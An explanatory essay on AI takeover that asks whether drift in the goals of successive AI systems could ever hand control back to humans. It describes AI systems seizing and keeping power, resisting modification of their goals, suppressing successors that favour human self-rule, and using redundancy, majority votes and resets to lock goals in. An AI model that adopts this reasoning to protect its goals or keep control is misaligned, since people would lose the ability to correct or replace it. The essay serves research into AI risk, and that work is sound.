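# Value drift across AI successors and the return of human control

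## The argument in outline

Value drift here means change in the goals of whoever holds power from one generation of AI systems to the next. The argument supposes that AI systems of roughly human ability have taken control of the world from humanity. These systems would probably build other AI systems or be displaced by them, and the successors might not share their goals. If no set of goals survives a long line of successors, AI rule need not be permanent, and there is some hope that power will eventually pass to systems willing to return it to humans.

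At first sight, history supports the hope that value drift would return control to humans, since no human regime has kept both its power and its purposes indefinitely. *AGI and lock-in*, a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions stable for very long periods, lists four things that unsettled past regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological or social change that favoured new values, and rebellion from within. Software does not age, but the other three could also trouble an AI ruler. AI development adds another source of change, because one model can shape another. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* likens this process to the game of telephone, in which an instruction to check work carefully might turn into an instruction to make work look carefully checked. Such drift is a danger for the people who build AI today, but the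 hope is that it would also end an AI ruler's control.

A fairly simple argument suggests that value drift across AI successors would probably not return control to humans. The argument assumes that humans have already lost control, so it helps to know first what such a loss would involve.

### How humanity might lose control

Human control is humanity's ability to decide its own future and to correct or replace the AI systems that affect it. Permanent disempowerment is any condition in which humanity has irreversibly lost the ability to determine its own future. Extinction is one such condition, but people could also survive and still be disempowered. Chimpanzees' survival and living conditions, for example, depend on what humans want, which chimpanzees can barely influence. Humans would be in roughly the same position if AI systems used their power to decide how people live. AI systems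 merely having the ability to dominate people would not be enough.

The definition requires a takeover to be permanent, so nobody could tell on the day it happened whether it met the definition, because that would also depend on every later holder of power. Human extinction, though, would make the loss of control permanent at once, since nobody would be left to give power back to. Drift can therefore return control to humans only if they survive the takeover, and some of the reasons for expecting AI to take control are also reasons for expecting it to kill everyone. People use resources that an AI could put to other ends, and they might interfere with its plans.

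An AI might be able to take control by surpassing people in a few fields that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, without being vastly cleverer overall. AI systems also process information faster than brains, do not tire, and can coordinate almost instantly. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough to train one can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies.

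AI systems might take control by force once they were confident of winning. Or people could hand it over gradually, giving AI more of the work, retiring as their own labour lost its value, and keeping their official titles while AI systems made the decisions. In this gradual scenario, the systems are at first content to work for people. Then competition, or something like cultural change among the systems, shifts their goals until they stop following human instructions. Value drift causes the loss of human control here, which is a reason for caution about proposals that rely on drift to restore it.

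Two ideas support much of the case for expecting the systems in power to have goals that leave no room for human control. The first is *orthogonality*, the thesis that a system can be extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Engineers can already use rewards to train a system to pursue an arbitrary score in a video game, and it keeps pursuing the score as it becomes more skilled. Similarly, a very capable AI might write excellent papers on ethics and have no motive to act on them.

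*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different goals call for the same means, including survival, resources and power. An AI that wanted to make paperclips and an AI that wanted to prove theorems would both do better if nobody could switch them off. Most goals therefore give an AI reason to hold power, and few give it reason to give power up. This inference is not conclusive, because human motives are a mix of drives, some of which make people wary of power, and the motives of AI systems might be equally mixed.

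### Why the first rulers would have successors

An AI of roughly human ability that held power would have much the same reasons to want better AI as companies have now. A more capable system is more useful for nearly any goal, and if several AI systems shared power, each would risk falling behind a rival that upgraded first. Such an AI would probably also have the skills to build better AI, since humans already do AI research.

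AI already does much of the work of developing new AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and credited roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People still direct the process. On Anthropic's own index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from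 under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Humans were still involved in every area that Anthropic measured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors on their own but could in the near future, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports.

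If each model speeds up work on the next, new generations could follow quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in practically every mental ability) within a year. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress. But even if the acceleration were much slower, the first AI to take control, if it had human-level ability, might rule only briefly. Which goals govern the long run would then depend on its successors almost from the start.

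### The five steps

No canonical paper makes the whole argument about what those successors would do. The outline below draws on the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity, work on whether a civilisation could keep its goals fixed, and scattered discussion of value drift, much of it on online forums.

1. AI systems hold power, and humans cannot retake it by force.
2. Later AI systems either keep the goals of the first controlling AI or drift away from them.
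3. If they keep those goals, nobody in power wants to restore human control.
4. If their goals drift without direction, the drift is unlikely to reach goals that favour restoration.
5. If some steady pressure directs the drift, that pressure does not favour restoration either.

So value drift alone will probably not restore human control.

Step 1 is close to a stipulation. If people could retake power by force, they would not have fully lost it and would not need to rely on drift. The step also becomes more likely to hold over time, since the successors would be more capable than the systems that had already beaten humanity. AI systems might still hand power back voluntarily, and the remaining steps are only about that kind of restoration.

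Step 2 distinguishes two rather different futures, although it looks like a truism because goals either change or they do not. In the first, AI systems escape the frailties of biology and design successors that share their values exactly, so the initial mix of values decides everything afterwards. In the second, they cannot copy their values so faithfully, and the values keep changing through random drift and competition. The hope that human control will return depends on the second future.

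The argument also needs values to keep changing for long enough, which is a bigger assumption than the phrase "sooner or later" suggests. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* compares a civilisation's goals to a golf ball that rolls about at random until it drops into a hole. The ball may never drop in, and a hard enough knock may dislodge it, but otherwise it stays there. Likewise, AI systems that had learned to preserve their goals robustly, for instance by checking each copy for errors, would tend to go on preserving them. A random walk can be relied on to reach remote places only if nothing stops it. Lock-in, a state in which the values of those in power have become very hard to change, would stop the drift at whatever values they then held, and there is no reason to think humans would like those values.

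Step 3 follows fairly directly from instrumental convergence: successors that inherit the first AI's goals inherit its reasons for holding on to power. One can imagine an AI that seized power for a limited purpose and always meant to return it. But such an AI favours restoration from the outset, and if control came back to humans, drift would deserve none of the credit. (Drift would, if anything, be the thing to fear.)

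An AI that wanted to keep its goals would also have reason to police the goals of its successors. People who expect friendly AI to stay friendly sometimes argue that a system that cares about human wishes would watch for new motives that might undermine that concern, and remove them while they were still weak. This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to unfriendly goals. An AI with no interest in human self-rule would treat an emerging wish to restore that self-rule as a fault to correct.

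Step 4 is supported by the rarity of goals that would lead an AI to return control to humans. Only a small fraction of the goals an AI could have involve human welfare at all, and an AI might favour human welfare without favouring human control. People on forums tend to make the point in passing, saying that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals are not those that people meant it to have, is unlikely to create an aligned one.

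A natural objection is that if humans found it hard to control the goals of a system cleverer than themselves, a misaligned AI should have the same difficulty when it builds its own successor. This seems right, but it shows only that the AI might fail to pass on its goals. If an AI devoted to paperclips botched the design of its successor, the successor might be devoted to staples instead, but it would take a very peculiar accident to make it devoted to letting humans govern themselves.

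Drift in the real world would seldom be purely random, however, so the argument depends heavily on step 5. Competition among AI systems would favour those that gathered and kept resources, and giving power to humans does neither. Dependence on human labour would give AI systems some reason to keep people content, but that reason would weaken as machines took over the work. The effect of reflection is harder to judge. Some philosophers hold that intelligence and good values tend to go together, and they observe that in people moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. If they are right, ever more capable successors might reason their way to respect for humanity. Defenders of orthogonality answer that an AI could be skilled at moral reasoning without being motivated to act on it. Anyone who finds this answer unconvincing has grounds to doubt step 5, but would still have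 to show that respect for humanity includes returning power to it.

None of this amounts to a proof that control could never come back. The conclusion is about probability, and a little notation makes clear what it would take to resist it. Let *k* be the chance that successors keep the first AI's goals, *u* the chance that their goals drift without direction, and *d* the chance that a steady pressure directs the drift, so that *k* + *u* + *d* = 1. Let *r*ₖ, *r*ᵤ and *r*_d be the chances of restoration in each of these cases. Then

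P(restoration) = *k r*ₖ + *u r*ᵤ + *d r*_d.

If steps 3 to 5 are right, all three values of *r* are low, and so is their weighted average. An optimist therefore needs a case that is both reasonably likely and reasonably favourable. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives directed drift an even chance, thinks it would lead to restoration one time in five, and sees no chance of restoration in the other cases. The overall chance of restoration is then one in ten. That is not negligible, given the stakes, but it is a poor reason to be relaxed about losing control. The division into cases is rough, because a real succession of AI systems might mix them, with goals that drift for a while and then stay fixed.

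The more serious grounds for optimism are circumstances that would make one of these numbers much higher than the argument assumes. Training on human writing might pull successors towards human-like values, which would be a steady pressure at least partly in people's favour, contrary to step 5. Or the first controlling AI might have a constraint that protects humans, such as a ban on killing them, and pass it on to its successors. Drift would then start near goals that leave people some room to govern themselves. That would make step 4 much weaker, because it depends largely on how far random changes would have to shift the AIs' goals.

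## Friendly values and human control are different things

A later AI system could come to resemble people, or to care about them, and still leave them with no power. Anyone who hopes that value drift will return control to humans therefore needs to distinguish resemblance, care and human control, which people often conflate when they talk about "good" or "aligned" successors.

*Human-like values* resemble people's values, including the selfish and domineering ones. *Human-friendly values* favour human welfare, whether or not they favour human control. *Human control* is people's ability to decide their future and to correct or replace AI systems. It is not one of the AI's values, and it depends on much besides them.

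An AI successor can be human-like, friendly to humans or under human control without being the other two. A successor with Napoleon's ambition would be human-like but unfriendly to humans. One that wanted people to be healthy and content, but had no pride, envy or affection of its own, would be friendly but hardly human-like. And people can control a system with hostile goals if they can see what it is doing and switch it off.

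Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by Tom Davidson, gives reasons to doubt that human-like values would be a good thing. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person using AI to do so. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness when people could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch a model in training far more closely than a society watches its members. He adds that the AI should be compared with the kind of person who would actually seize power, who is likely to be unusually callous and self-obsessed, and that people are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge.

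An AI takeover would also reflect badly on the AI, but Davidson thinks it would mainly show that training had failed to make the system *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction, and would be weaker evidence that training had failed to give it good values. His ranking of the two takeovers is speculative, because training rewards models for appearing kind, and he concedes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity. The distinction between good values and corrigibility does not depend on the ranking, since drift could make an AI kinder than most people without making it any more willing to give up power.

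### How AI power could disempower people

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes two meanings of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. *Power-to* is the ability to do a wide range of things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. But both parties can gain power-to, as when a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the patients gain health. Instrumental convergence is fundamentally a claim about power-to, so a further argument is needed to show that people would end up with less power, for instance because the AI takes resources they need or finds it useful to rule them.

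Bales then describes three ways people could lose out. *Domination* is illegitimate power over them, so a basketball coach who directs a willing team for its own good does not dominate it. *Incapacitation* means people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and some sense of purpose. *Disenfranchisement* means people lose influence over the shape of civilisation.

These losses need not end together. An AI has most reason to rule people while it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their labour or fears their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and suggests that an AI might leave people alone once it had passed through, particularly if its goals were narrow. People could then recover much of their everyday freedom without any change in the AI's values, but they would still have no say over the wider civilisation.

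Being left alone also falls short of being in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. It gives four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They must have a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. Their means of acting must be adequate to overcome whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system, including any people or machines with goals of their own, must work in roughly the same direction. Humanity exercised something like this kind of control when it noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and enforced the ban.

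Any of these requirements can fail without an AI taking charge. For example, people might lose the habit of making decisions after relying on AI for too long. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control even if no AI gains it. Similarly, an AI could give up control without humans being able to take it back. Recovery is often possible, as when a lorry driver regains control after skidding on a wet road. But recovery on a larger scale requires systems that can withstand the failure and rebuild.

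Their account does not require people to control AI systems directly, as long as people can still get what they care about. The definition of human control used here is stricter, because an AI that people could neither correct nor replace might overturn any goal they set. Neither definition requires perfect control. Restoring control would mean regaining something like the influence humanity had before, which was never complete.

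### What restoration would take

Since humans cannot retake power by force, restoration has four conditions:

1. A successor wants to return control, or is indifferent to keeping it.
2. It can return control even if rival AI systems object.
3. Humans still exist.
4. Humans have the skills, institutions and infrastructure to take over.

Instrumental convergence suggests that indifference to control would be rare. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper on human override of AI, gives a more specific reason to expect this: while people have the final say, an agent cannot put a limit on the chance that they will overrule its goal, whatever the goal is. To be indifferent, an AI would need goals so modest that control made no difference to them. Bales gives the example of a system that only has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute. Such a system seems an unlikely ruler. An AI with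 much more ambitious goals could also satisfy the condition if a constraint required it to hand back control.

An AI's willingness to return control to people would not be enough if competition prevented it. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, describes a world in which organisations run by AI compete with one another and people keep a formal right to switch the systems off. An organisation that used this right might fall behind those that did not. Each group of people would also prefer the others to use it first, so that its own organisation could pull ahead. These are scenarios from an early draft, not findings. But GideonF assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI that shuts down when asked, so the scenarios suggest that human control could fail to return even if many AI systems had no objection. One reader suggests a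 happier outcome, in which a single AI wins the competition and then gives people back some decisions, though this would require the winning AI to be willing to do so.

The longer people have to wait for an AI with favourable goals, the more likely they are to die out first. Their ability to govern would also erode over time. Chin and colleagues recount how Klarna, a payments company, introduced an AI system that it said did the work of 700 customer service agents. Service quality fell, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to rehire staff. Klarna could reverse course because people still knew how to do the job. After many generations of AI rule, there might be nobody who had run a power grid or a court.

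Drift in values can satisfy only the first condition. Changing a successor's values will not defeat a rival, bring back the dead or train an engineer. Drift might produce a well-meaning successor that spends decades teaching people to govern themselves, but the teaching would still have to succeed. Drift might also remove the problem of rivals if it made every AI system favour restoring human control, but that would require far more than one lucky successor.

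The conditions can be put in the notation of probability. Let *W* mean that a successor is willing, *A* that it is able to overcome its rivals, *H* that humans exist, and *S* that they have the skills and systems they need. Then

P(restoration) ≤ P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*) × P(*H* | *W*, *A*) × P(*S* | *W*, *A*, *H*).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a willing successor and a 50% chance of each remaining condition, given those before it. The chance of restoration is then at most 2.5%. A successor that wanted restoration would work to bring about the other conditions, which could make the later probabilities much higher. An indifferent successor might not, which is why the formula gives an upper limit.

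### Five hard cases

An AI guardian could give everyone food, medicine, leisure and safety but keep every decision about the future for itself. Its values would be friendly and people could live well under it, but it would not have restored human control, because people would have no say in those decisions. Chin and colleagues' definition of control supports this conclusion, since people would receive these comforts whatever they did. Similarly, people want the sun to rise, and it does, but they don't control it. A guardian that usually granted people's requests would be a harder case. People would control it only if it would also grant requests it thought bad for them, above all a request to replace it.

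An AI with ordinary human ambition might want status, security and admirers. People would probably find it easier to understand and bargain with than an AI devoted to paperclips. But ambition is a reason to keep power, so this AI would not have restored human control either. Only a few human rulers have given up power, so being human is evidently not enough to make a ruler do so. Davidson's worry about the sort of person who seizes power applies less to a successor that inherits it, since inheritance does not select for ruthlessness in the same way. Davidson also suggests that a ruler with a secure position and plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat people. These points are reasons to expect somewhat better treatment, but they don't give the AI a reason to step down.

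If a successor handed all its power to one small group of people, disenfranchisement in Bales's sense would end. He applies the term only where no human process plays a central role, and even the whims of a single dictator count as a human process. But human control in the full sense belongs to humanity, and most people would be as powerless as before. Human control depends on whether everyone else can correct or replace the people in charge, not on how many are in charge, since an elected parliament is also small. Everyone else might never manage to do so, because, as GideonF points out, a dictator whose AI systems did the work and the fighting would not need to worry about strikes, protests or mutinies.

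Opinion is most divided about the reserve, a case in which Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. He thinks this would leave humanity largely disenfranchised, but admits that some would deny it is disempowerment and that the choice of word depends partly on how bad one thinks the outcome is. By contrast, Vladimir Nesov, a reader of GideonF's post, argues that personal autonomy means being in charge of one's own affairs, not of the whole world, and that the same could be true of a human civilisation with ample resources.

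Whether humans regain control within the reserve depends on what protects it. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone out of concern for human autonomy. Or, as Bales also suggests, humans might have weapons destructive enough to make an attack not worth the risk. Such a deterrent would give people back control over their own affairs for as long as it worked, even if the AI systems cared nothing for them. If only goodwill protected the reserve, people would govern themselves by permission, which a later AI could withdraw. Humanity would not recover its chance to shape the wider future in either case.

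Finally, a distant successor might recreate humans after they had died out, perhaps from genetic records, so extinction would not necessarily make the loss of control permanent. But bringing back the species would not in itself bring back control, because the AI would choose which people to make, raise the first of them and teach them what to want. Bales notes that shaping people's preferences is itself a way of exercising power. If the AI later withdrew and the new population could govern itself, human control would exist again. Whether to call that restoration depends on whether one thinks the new people are the same humanity, though those who died would have regained nothing either way.

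### Whether restoration is what matters

All five verdicts assume that control is worth having, and the guardian is the hardest case for that assumption. If people under its rule were healthy, chose their own work and friends, and rarely noticed who governed, an ordinary person might lose little by living under it. Most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation, and a commenter on GideonF's post observes that even a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably get a particular data centre turned off. Humans in charge also start wars and make enormous mistakes. If control matters because it helps people live well, and they would live better without it, then returning control to them could be a poor use of the guardian's power.

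The obvious reply is that whoever provides welfare at their own discretion can stop providing it, and so can their successors. This reply is especially strong when values can drift, because a kind guardian's successor may not be kind. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's goodwill, and lost goodwill never returns, the chance that it lasts through twenty successions is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After fifty, it is about 8%.

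Defenders of the guardian can answer that it might lock in its good values before they drift. Or, as Bales suggests, a group of AI systems might set up institutions that limit what any member can do to people. Human rule does not guarantee lasting kindness either, because the values of human rulers also change. So far the disagreement is about facts. Two people who cared only about welfare could disagree over whether it would last longer under AI or under human self-rule, and evidence about the stability of AI goals could in principle change their minds.

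Even if they agreed that the guardian and all its successors would always be kind, some people would still object. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people in this position would be like the pets of kind owners. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable*, Pettit contrasts escaping interference because the powerful happen to like you with "being more or less invulnerable to it". *Digital Domination*, a 2025 paper that applies this republican view of liberty to AI, contrasts it with the older idea that freedom is the absence of interference. On the older view, people would be free if the guardian left them alone. No discovery about AI could settle this part of the dispute, because it concerns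 what freedom is and how much it matters compared with welfare.

The republican standard is also hard to meet. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a 2026 paper on authority under large gaps in ability, points out that existing institutions avoid domination, to the extent they do, because people can monitor, contest and override their decisions. If an AI is vastly more capable than its overseers, the gap gives it uncontrolled power over them, and reforming the institutions would not close the gap. A superintelligent successor could therefore announce that humans were back in charge and still dominate them, since it could change its mind. To restore control by this standard, it would have to shut itself down or leave people with a way to stop it that it could not take away.

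That remedy has its own problem, because a human right to switch off an AI at any time, for any reason, is arbitrary power over the AI, as *The Veto Variable* acknowledges. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, the argument against the guardian might also apply to putting humans back in charge. Bales allows that in a mixed society of people and AI systems, it could be just for the AI systems to have more influence if they had moral status and far outnumbered people. He adds that this would not make it a good idea to create such a society.

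## Why successors might differ, and whether the first AI could prevent it

Restoring human control requires a successor that is willing to give up power. If the first controlling AI is unwilling, such a successor can appear only if goals change at some point in the succession. They could change through imperfect training, learning, or reflection, or because a rival takes over. The first AI would have reason to prevent all of these, and the chance of restoration depends heavily on whether it could.

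### How goals come to differ

Developers shape a modern AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, and the system ends up with whatever goals those rewards happen to produce. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training world always had more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half of them were now useless.

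*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system learns to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, and keeps pursuing it even when it no longer leads to reward. Humans are an example. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people want things such as food and sex, and learning about evolution has not much changed what they want. Salib thinks misgeneralisation is the normal result of training by reward, because many different goals earn the same reward in training and a concrete goal is easier to plan around than an abstract one. An AI that trained its successor by reward would run the same risk.

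Even a system that left training with the right goals might lose them as it learned more. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, with no separate part that holds goals. *AGI and lock-in* points out that if an AI's values are like this, we cannot be sure that new facts and rules of thumb will never shift them. Goals also depend on concepts, which can change. An AI charged with preserving democracy might meet new institutions that its concept of democracy neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes. In deciding whether they were democratic, it would partly decide what its goal was.

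Then there is deliberate revision. An AI might think its goals over and conclude that they were confused or mistaken. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goals. An AI that wanted to do whatever it would endorse after long reflection would welcome the change, while one devoted to paperclips would regard it as damage. (Whether reflection tends towards any particular values is a separate question.)

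Even if an AI keeps its own goals perfectly, rivals could displace it and change the goals that rule the world, unless it is strong enough to keep them all down. Robin Hanson, an economist quoted in the Reducing Suffering essay, allows that designers might build AI systems whose values sit in small, well-protected modules. He still expects the overall values of such systems to drift, because influence would pass from some of them to others. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the essay, adds that some of these shifts would come from luck, since investments pay off unequally and wars destroy a larger share of some parties' property than others'. Other shifts would happen because weaker powers band together against whichever is strongest.

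### The first AI's own alignment problem

The standard argument that AI endangers humans assumes that alignment (giving an AI the goals its maker intends) is hard. Salib argues that alignment would be about as hard for an AI as for us.

A successor could compete with the AI that built it even if both were trained with the same objective function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. The first AI can copy the function's code, which seems to give it an advantage in passing on its goals. But suppose an AI that makes paperclips trains a more capable successor with such a copy. If the function gives credit only for clips that the system itself makes, the successor will want to make the clips itself and will compete with the first AI for the world's steel.

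Suppose instead that both systems are scored by the same function, so that they succeed or fail together. Their goals can still diverge through misgeneralisation. Perhaps the first AI made its clips by bending wire and came to value the bending itself. Its successor might discover that casting is quicker and come to value casting. The successor would score higher on the original function, but the first AI would consider it a waste of metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to pass on its actual goals, which are spread across billions of parameters that it may be no better at interpreting than its human developers were.

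The AI would not avoid the problem by modifying itself, because the modified system might also have different goals. If so, it would not want to change back, as Salib told readers who raised the point on the AI Alignment Forum. Even exact copies could have conflicting goals. If the goal is "bend as much metal as *I* can", a thousand copies have a thousand competing goals. Large groups of agents, like companies and governments, also often do things that none of their members wants.

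The comparison with humans is persuasive for AI systems built by present methods, but it isn't exact. An AI can run experiments on copies of itself that nobody could run on a person. It could have thousands of copies study a single neural network, part by part. If it ruled without rivals, it could also use methods too slow and expensive for a company racing its competitors. A human-level AI in power might fail to align a successor this year but succeed after a century of work.

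### Methods for keeping goals fixed

An AI would have a motive for doing that work. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. He gives the example of a book-loving agent whose goals an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning books. Its future self would destroy books as well as stop collecting them, so the agent, judging by its present goals, has a strong reason to prevent the change. Omohundro accepts that there are exceptions, such as an AI facing destruction, which might accept a change that saved some of its goals rather than lose everything.

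*AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the fullest account of how an AI that wants to keep its goals could do so. If an institution staffed by AI keeps many copies of a record of its goals and restores any damaged copy from the majority, the chance of losing the original falls exponentially with the number of copies. The institution can protect computation in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer. The hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long computations are feasible.

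Storage protects only the record of the goals, however. The AI systems that act on the record have to learn about the world, and learning might change them. So the institution could keep a copy of the original AI that had learned nothing since the beginning. When a hard decision came up, the institution would start this copy afresh and tell it only what it needed to judge the case. It could also brief several such copies in different ways and let them argue. If their verdicts depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, that would suggest something other than the merits of the case was influencing them.

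For everyday work, the institution could reset its systems often, before they strayed far from a version it had tested. Where a job required long experience, fresher systems could supervise the experienced ones and block anything catastrophic. Majority votes would deal with errors that affected copies at random. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that six or more had drifted, enough to win a vote, would be only about 3 in 10,000. But voting would not protect against an argument that would persuade all eleven.

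The first controlling AI would most need help with successors smarter than itself, but the available methods are weaker for these. *AGI and lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, who would outnumber it and have more computing power. A system with different goals might behave well until it received an input its testers could not have faked, such as the factors of an enormous number. The testers could supervise it whenever such an input appeared, or try to read its intentions directly, though nobody knows how readable future systems will be. An institution that found this too risky could refuse to build anything smarter, or even forbid philosophy or all technological progress.

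*AGI and lock-in* concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This claim is about feasibility and is fairly hedged, since the arguments do not rule out every possible source of drift. It also assumes that somebody has already aligned human-level AI, and it does not cover what would happen after an AI takeover, when the AI in power might not have solved alignment. The methods do not require good goals or a human institution, though. Stability could also come in stages, since an AI that was confident of keeping its goals for thirty years could spend that time learning how to keep them for three hundred.

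### Whether small risks add up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known case that ordinary caution would not be enough. In a passage that Reducing Suffering quotes, he imagines an AI that modifies itself a billion times in succession. If each modification has its own independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals, and corrupted goals never recover, the chance that the goals survive *n* modifications is

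P(goals survive) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each modification has a one in a thousand chance of changing an AI's goals, the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving a hundred modifications, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion modifications, the risk from each would have to be about one in ten billion. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI should prove that each change is correct before making it. He thought this would give the AI some chance of keeping its goals, but would not make it safe.

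In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that we should expect tens of modifications, not billions. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than thirteen times as productive (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8). After a few rounds like that, he argues, the AI would be so much better at designing AI that its earlier precautions would be obsolete. With ten changes and a 1% risk in each, the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving. He also notes that old versions can monitor new ones, and that a bug is unlikely to subtly change a program's goals while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. He was writing about AI that shares our values, but these points apply equally to an AI with any other goals.

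Christiano also observes that the failures of related changes tend to be correlated, which greatly affects the result of the formula. Suppose a method of self-modification is equally likely to be perfectly sound or to have a flaw that corrupts the goals in 1% of changes. The average risk per change is then 0.5%, and the formula gives about a 0.7% chance that the goals survive a thousand changes. The true chance is about 50%, because in half of all cases the method is sound and never corrupts the goals.

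The risk might also fall with practice. If it were 1% for the first change, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on, the chance of ever losing the goals would be less than 1.2%, however many changes followed. Even if every change carries some risk, drift is bound to happen eventually only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. An AI that became better at alignment as it became better at everything else might well shrink them fast enough, but there is no guarantee that these abilities would improve together.

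All these calculations assume a definite set of goals to preserve, but Reducing Suffering gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Future AI might be more like a society than a single agent, with many parts pursuing their own ends and no overall goal written down. The "values" of such a society would change with its membership, as those of an economy do. Computer systems are also far easier to alter than brains. Humans have long shared some values partly because their brains are alike and change slowly, and AI systems could lack that source of stability.

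Tomasik also suspects there may be a trade-off between designs simple enough to prove things about and designs that can keep learning without limit. Competing AI systems would be under pressure to choose designs that keep learning, without checking them. But he grants that a central authority could edit rebellious impulses out of its members' code, which no human dictator could do. He leans towards thinking that goal preservation is pretty hard, and he expects a great deal of drift before anyone achieves it.

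These doubts are more serious for some AI takeovers than for others. A single AI with an explicit goal and no rivals could take its time and use every method in *AGI and lock-in*. Many AI systems with complicated goals, all watching one another, could use few of those methods, so their successors would be much more likely to drift.

### Declining to build a successor

An AI that could not align a successor might choose not to build one. Salib argues that many AI systems would make this choice for the same reason people have to avoid building superintelligence, which is that the new system might destroy its builders or thwart their goals. His talk of AI "fearing" things can be read as a metaphor for how a system pursuing its goals would act. He argues that an AI's behaviour depends on three abilities and on which of the six possible orders it acquires them in: improving itself, recognising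 the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to humans, according to Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
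| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should usually come first. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. The other two abilities also seem to require recognising the risk. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it.

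AI systems have so far had little say in what their successors are like. Claude already helps Anthropic build its successors, but it works under human direction, and it is unclear whether it has lasting goals that a successor could betray. Its help is therefore weak evidence about what an AI in power would do.

Salib is writing about AI systems in a world run by humans, and his danger ratings don't mean the same thing after a takeover. He calls the third order safe because the pause gives people time to solve alignment first. If people have already lost control, the pause only prolongs the rule of the AI that took over. He also finds the orders in which alignment comes early less worrying than they look, because they are likely only if alignment is easy, in which case humans would probably solve it too. But once humans have lost control, easy alignment lets the first AI make its goals permanent.

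An AI might also become more capable in ways that put its goals at little risk, such as building faster chips, gathering better information or running short-lived copies. Turchin argues in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018) that small gains in hardware, learning and code could together produce a mild form of superintelligence without repeated self-redesign. Salib replies that even a large increase in speed might change how a mind sets its priorities, though he regards hardware as a relatively safe route. An AI that stopped replacing itself might therefore still grow more capable.

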